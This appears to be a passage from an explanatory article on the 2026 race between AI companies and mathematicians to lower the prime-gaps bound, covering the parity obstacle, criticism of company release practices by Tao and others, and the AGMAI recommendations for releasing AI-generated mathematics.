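The last row corresponds to the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, under which Maynard proved H1 ≤ 12. Su expected other researchers or AI teams to beat 186 soon, and Sharifi's manuscript was already dated before the interview. But Su also said that finer numerical optimisation cannot be expected to overcome the parity problem, the final obstacle.

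The obstacle involves parity, which here means whether an integer has an even or an odd number of prime factors. A prime has one, so any two primes have the same parity. The set of integers n for which n and n + 2 have opposite parities therefore contains no n that is the smaller member of a twin prime pair.

A sieve works with counts of integers in remainder classes. The kept numbers should give about the same counts as an ordinary half of all the integers, since parity appears to behave like a coin toss. A proof of the twin prime conjecture from such counts alone would therefore also imply that there are twin primes among the kept numbers, which contain none.

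The same argument rules out a bound of 4. Suppose we consider the triple n, n + 2, n + 6 and keep only those n for which n + 2 differs in parity from both n and n + 6. This removes every pair of primes with a gap of 2 or 4 from the triple. But since there are only two parities, n and n + 6 then have the same parity, and nothing prevents both from being prime. A sieve could therefore still prove a bound of 6.

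## How mathematicians judged the companies' conduct

Terence Tao, the most prominent critic, apparently called the companies' race an "unedifying spectacle" on 3 September, the day of both announcements, and theHigherGeometer repeated the phrase with approval that evening. Tao had a stake in the matter because he had started the project that set the 2014 record of 246. But he was not hostile to AI. 梦晨 reports that in March 2026 Tao told a meeting at UCLA that AI was ready for use in mathematics and theoretical physics because it now saved more time than it wasted.

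The people who celebrated also had a stake. Ken Ono, who called it the craziest day in the history of number theory, had co-written Axiom's paper, and Weijie Su worked for OpenAI. 新智元 quotes Su as saying that he was witnessing the birth of a new age of intelligence. It also quotes Axiom's team as saying that the distance between a human dream and a mathematical proof can shrink from a lifetime to a few hours. These remarks are about the achievement and do not address any complaint about the companies' conduct.

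### Keeping a result for a product launch

When passing on the rumour of 22 August, theHigherGeometer objected to the alleged reason for the delay. Science by press release, done for income or the share price, "always feels icky to me", the user wrote. The user would have accepted a journal's embargo, though mathematicians rarely publish in journals that have one.

By Su's account, OpenAI first improved on 246 on 15 August, 19 days before the announcement, and spent part of that time lowering the bound further. Mathematicians often wait much longer to announce a result. Stadlmann reportedly held back a first proof for several months, and nobody seems to have blamed her. The complaint therefore depends on OpenAI's motive for waiting, which the timing of the launch suggests but does not prove.

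Some mathematicians had already lost patience with OpenAI over credit for other results. In August, one of them, Fournier-Facio, told Scientific American (2026) that the company was now "fully participating in high-level research" and should meet the same academic standards as everyone else. A statement in the same article, apparently from OpenAI, promised small updates to the disputed paper, "consistent with standard academic practice". That practice allows ample time to check and write up a proof, but not to schedule its publication around product releases.

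OpenAI does not seem to have answered the charge about prime gaps directly. It came closest on 21 September, when it disclosed that a newer internal model had solved more than 100 other open problems. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the pace had surprised the company's mathematicians and led to internal discussions about how best to inform the field. This is a reasonable ground for holding back a hundred results for a few weeks, but it is harder to apply to a single bound.

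### Racing within hours

Tao set out his objections at length a few days after the announcements. According to 梦晨, a rumour about a different problem prompted the post, but Tao used prime gaps as his example because he had seen a race in that area before. After Zhang's proof in 2013, several people hurried to announce improvements, and Tao recalled that the time pressure led them to explain and check their work less carefully. On 4 June 2013 he proposed the Polymath project to turn the competition into a collaboration.

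The 2026 releases show similar signs of haste, such as the outdated numbers in Axiom's draft and the unreviewed formal statements in OpenAI's Lean file. Neither problem affects the bounds, but the companies could probably have fixed both in a few more weeks.

Others thought the critics were idealising the past. In an online discussion of Tao's views, one commenter pointed to Gauss's competitiveness and the quarrel between Newton and Leibniz. Another replied that mathematics had become far more collegial over the last 70 to 100 years, and that few people wanted the old feuds back. A third compared the situation to chess, writing that losing to a grandmaster is fine but nobody wants to play an opponent who is using an engine.

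The events of 2013 support both sides. Mathematicians raced each other that year without any AI companies involved, and Tao thought the race harmful enough to try to stop it. But Lewko could take the lead then just by choosing a better tuple. In 2026 Axiom used a computing cluster and OpenAI used a model that outsiders could not yet try, so few mathematicians could have competed on equal terms.

On 5 September, Tao (2026) suggested that companies compete to be the first to announce "a new mathematical insight" instead of a solution. By that measure, OpenAI did better than Axiom. OpenAI's way of splitting the cube of each prime between two divisors is a new idea that others can use, whereas Axiom's bound of 212 comes mostly from carefully optimising Stadlmann's method.

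### What Stadlmann lost

Stadlmann held the record for three days. Her preprint contains no complaint about the companies, and her reported remark that she could not compete with a company's computing power is not an accusation of misconduct. The mathematicians who praised her had ties to the problem or to her. 梦晨 reports that Tao called her proof an outstanding effort in the spirit of Polymath's original arguments, and stressed that she had worked alone with traditional numerical methods. James Maynard, her former supervisor, whose sieve underlies all three new proofs, said that computation was one of her strengths and crucial to the result.

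Stadlmann lost some of the attention that a first improvement in twelve years would normally bring, and the chance to improve her own bound. Kowal (2026), in *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni*, reports that mathematicians consider a bound of 212 close to what she could have reached with more time and computing power. Kowal does not name them, but the proofs support their view, since Axiom's main step was a search that Stadlmann had suggested.

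The two companies contributed to this loss in different ways. OpenAI reached 186 by another method and would have overtaken Stadlmann even if she had got to 212. But news of its work seems to have led her to publish before she had finished optimising. Axiom, which gave her the fullest credit, then did that optimising, the improvement that was most clearly hers to make.

In the companies' defence, anyone may improve on a public preprint, and both papers credit Stadlmann's work. Others also improved Zhang's bound within a week in 2013, without harming his reputation. The comparison is inexact because Zhang had proved that a finite bound exists at all, so the particular number hardly mattered. Stadlmann's method is also worth more than her number, but a non-specialist can see only that 212 is a better bound than 240.

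### Rumours and secrecy

According to a second-hand account, Stadlmann published early because of a rumour about AI. Tao also feared the opposite reaction, that mathematicians would stop telling anyone what they were working on.

Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI started work on the problem because of a rumour and announced a solution on 8 September. Willison also reports that Tristan Buckmaster, who had spent almost a year on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, publicly objected to the company's conduct. Within a day, Willison had quoted Tao's warning that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can set off a huge AI effort to solve it before the original project has reached its full potential. Tao added that researchers might therefore stop sharing promising directions, which would reverse centuries of open science.

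Tao does not name a problem in the quoted passage, but he was almost certainly thinking of Navier–Stokes, which fits the timing and OpenAI's account of how that work began. Prime gaps fit much less well, because Su mentions no rumour in his account of how he chose that problem. The remark is therefore not evidence that OpenAI targeted Stadlmann's result.

For prime gaps, the rumour's known effect was to make Stadlmann's method public sooner. This was bad for her but useful to others, who could build on her ideas within days. Mathematicians also kept work secret before AI, and one commenter recalled that Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for seven years. Tao's prediction may still prove right, because a mathematician who expects a company to finish the work in a few days has a much stronger reason for secrecy than Wiles had.

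### What the race might cost mathematics

To explain what he thought was at stake, Tao imagined that today's AI companies had existed in 2005, when Goldston and colleagues developed their method. In his story, which 梦晨 retells, the companies spend millions of dollars on computing and lower the bound to the low hundreds within a month. Progress then stalls, and the companies move on to another benchmark. Mathematicians consider the problem exhausted, and nobody writes up the arguments properly or teaches them.

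Around 2010, one of the few mathematicians still in the field extracts the equivalent of Maynard's sieve from hundreds of pages of AI output. The mathematician keeps it secret because publishing it would start another race, and gives up two years later without proving the twin prime conjecture. In 2013, Zhang is still working in a sandwich shop, and Maynard has gone into another area.

In reality, Maynard's sieve became a standard tool that number theorists apply to many other problems and teach in advanced courses. The companies in Tao's story have presumably found much the same idea, or they could not have reached a bound in the low hundreds, but nobody understands it early enough to use it on other problems. Tao cited Goodhart's law, the observation that optimising a measure need not advance the goal behind it.

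This has not happened in the autumn of 2026. Both companies published papers that a specialist can read, and Kapila has already applied OpenAI's methods to clusters of three primes. But this is only mildly reassuring, because Maynard's sieve was in textbooks long before the companies started working on the problem. They had less opportunity to obscure an important idea than they would have had in 2005.

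Tao did not think such harm was inevitable. He cited the solution of Erdős problem 1026 as an example of AI and mathematicians working together to advance both the answer and people's understanding of the subject. He criticized companies that make no attempt at human understanding, work without specialists, do not submit papers for peer review and use AI only to reach a number. This description does not fit Axiom very well, since number theorists helped write its paper. It fits OpenAI better, since its paper names no person who takes responsibility for the argument.

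Aaronson (2026) argues in *The Mathocalypse* for welcoming such results. He was writing in October about OpenAI's release of 372 results, but his argument also applies to prime gaps. Once the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas, he writes, they could use them in many new ways, some of practical value. He considers this another reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics. He and Tao both want human understanding to remain central, but Aaronson expects it to follow the results, while Tao fears that quick results will leave too few people with a reason to seek it.

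### The declaration and the recommendations

On 11 September, 25 Fields Medallists, including Tao and Maynard, published a declaration, which Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). It does not mention prime gaps or name a company, but Tao says it grew out of discussions over the previous week, which would have begun at about the time of the prime gaps announcements. Pierre Deligne, whose work underlies the estimates that OpenAI's Lean proof assumes, also signed it.

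The medallists object that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. The two prime gaps papers do better on citation. The declaration proposes no specific rules, and Tao regretted that its urgency had left no time for wider consultation.

OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead formed an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), which has nine members and no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026), who had also signed the declaration, stresses in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members are unpaid and that nobody from OpenAI takes part in their conversations.

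The group asked mathematicians for their views, received more than 600 replies and published its advice on 29 September. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. It then recommends how companies that do so anyway should release the results. The table compares its main points with how OpenAI released the bound of 186 almost four weeks earlier.

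| Recommendation | OpenAI's release of the bound of 186 |
|---|---|
| Publish as soon as possible | 19 days after the first improvement on 246, by Su's account |
| Cite the origin of related ideas, even if the model found them independently | Cites Polymath and Stadlmann's 2025 paper, and mentions her bound of 240 |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Company website and the company's own GitHub repository |
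| Do not use results to market models | Included in the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra |
| Give the model, prompts, summarised reasoning, time and estimated cost | Gives the model and an abridged record of its reasoning |
| Formalise the proof as far as possible and state what is missing | Lean proof with a list of its hypotheses |
| Document how AI came to be used on the problem | Not in the paper, though Su later described it in an interview |

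AGMAI recommends the traditional course of a preprint, peer review and talks when a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it. Axiom's paper seems to belong in this category because it has nine named authors, but the company put the draft on its own website.

The recommendations for an initial release are that companies publish quickly and cite earlier ideas. They do not cover Stadlmann's situation, in which a company learns that somebody else is about to publish on the same problem. Publishing quickly could even make that situation worse.

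OpenAI followed some of the advice when it released its 372 results on 6 October. It reported how many problems it had posed, which partly addressed the complaint about hidden failures that theHigherGeometer had made before the prime gaps launch. According to Leech and colleagues, it also kept a public history of changes, and by 10 October three proofs had been removed and 14 others had needed repairs. But it withheld nearly all the prompts and again used its own repository.

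Some critics objected to the testing itself, however well it was documented. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from the advisory group AGMAI while ignoring its central request, to stop testing internal models on such problems. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", the association wrote. The accusation is fair about the testing but weaker about the release, because AGMAI also wanted companies to publish any significant results they already had.

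Aaronson asked readers to imagine G. H. Hardy telling Ramanujan that nobody had asked for his identities, and pointed out that the association speaks only for its members. But he was glad that mathematicians had begun pressing the companies to behave better, and wanted them to continue.
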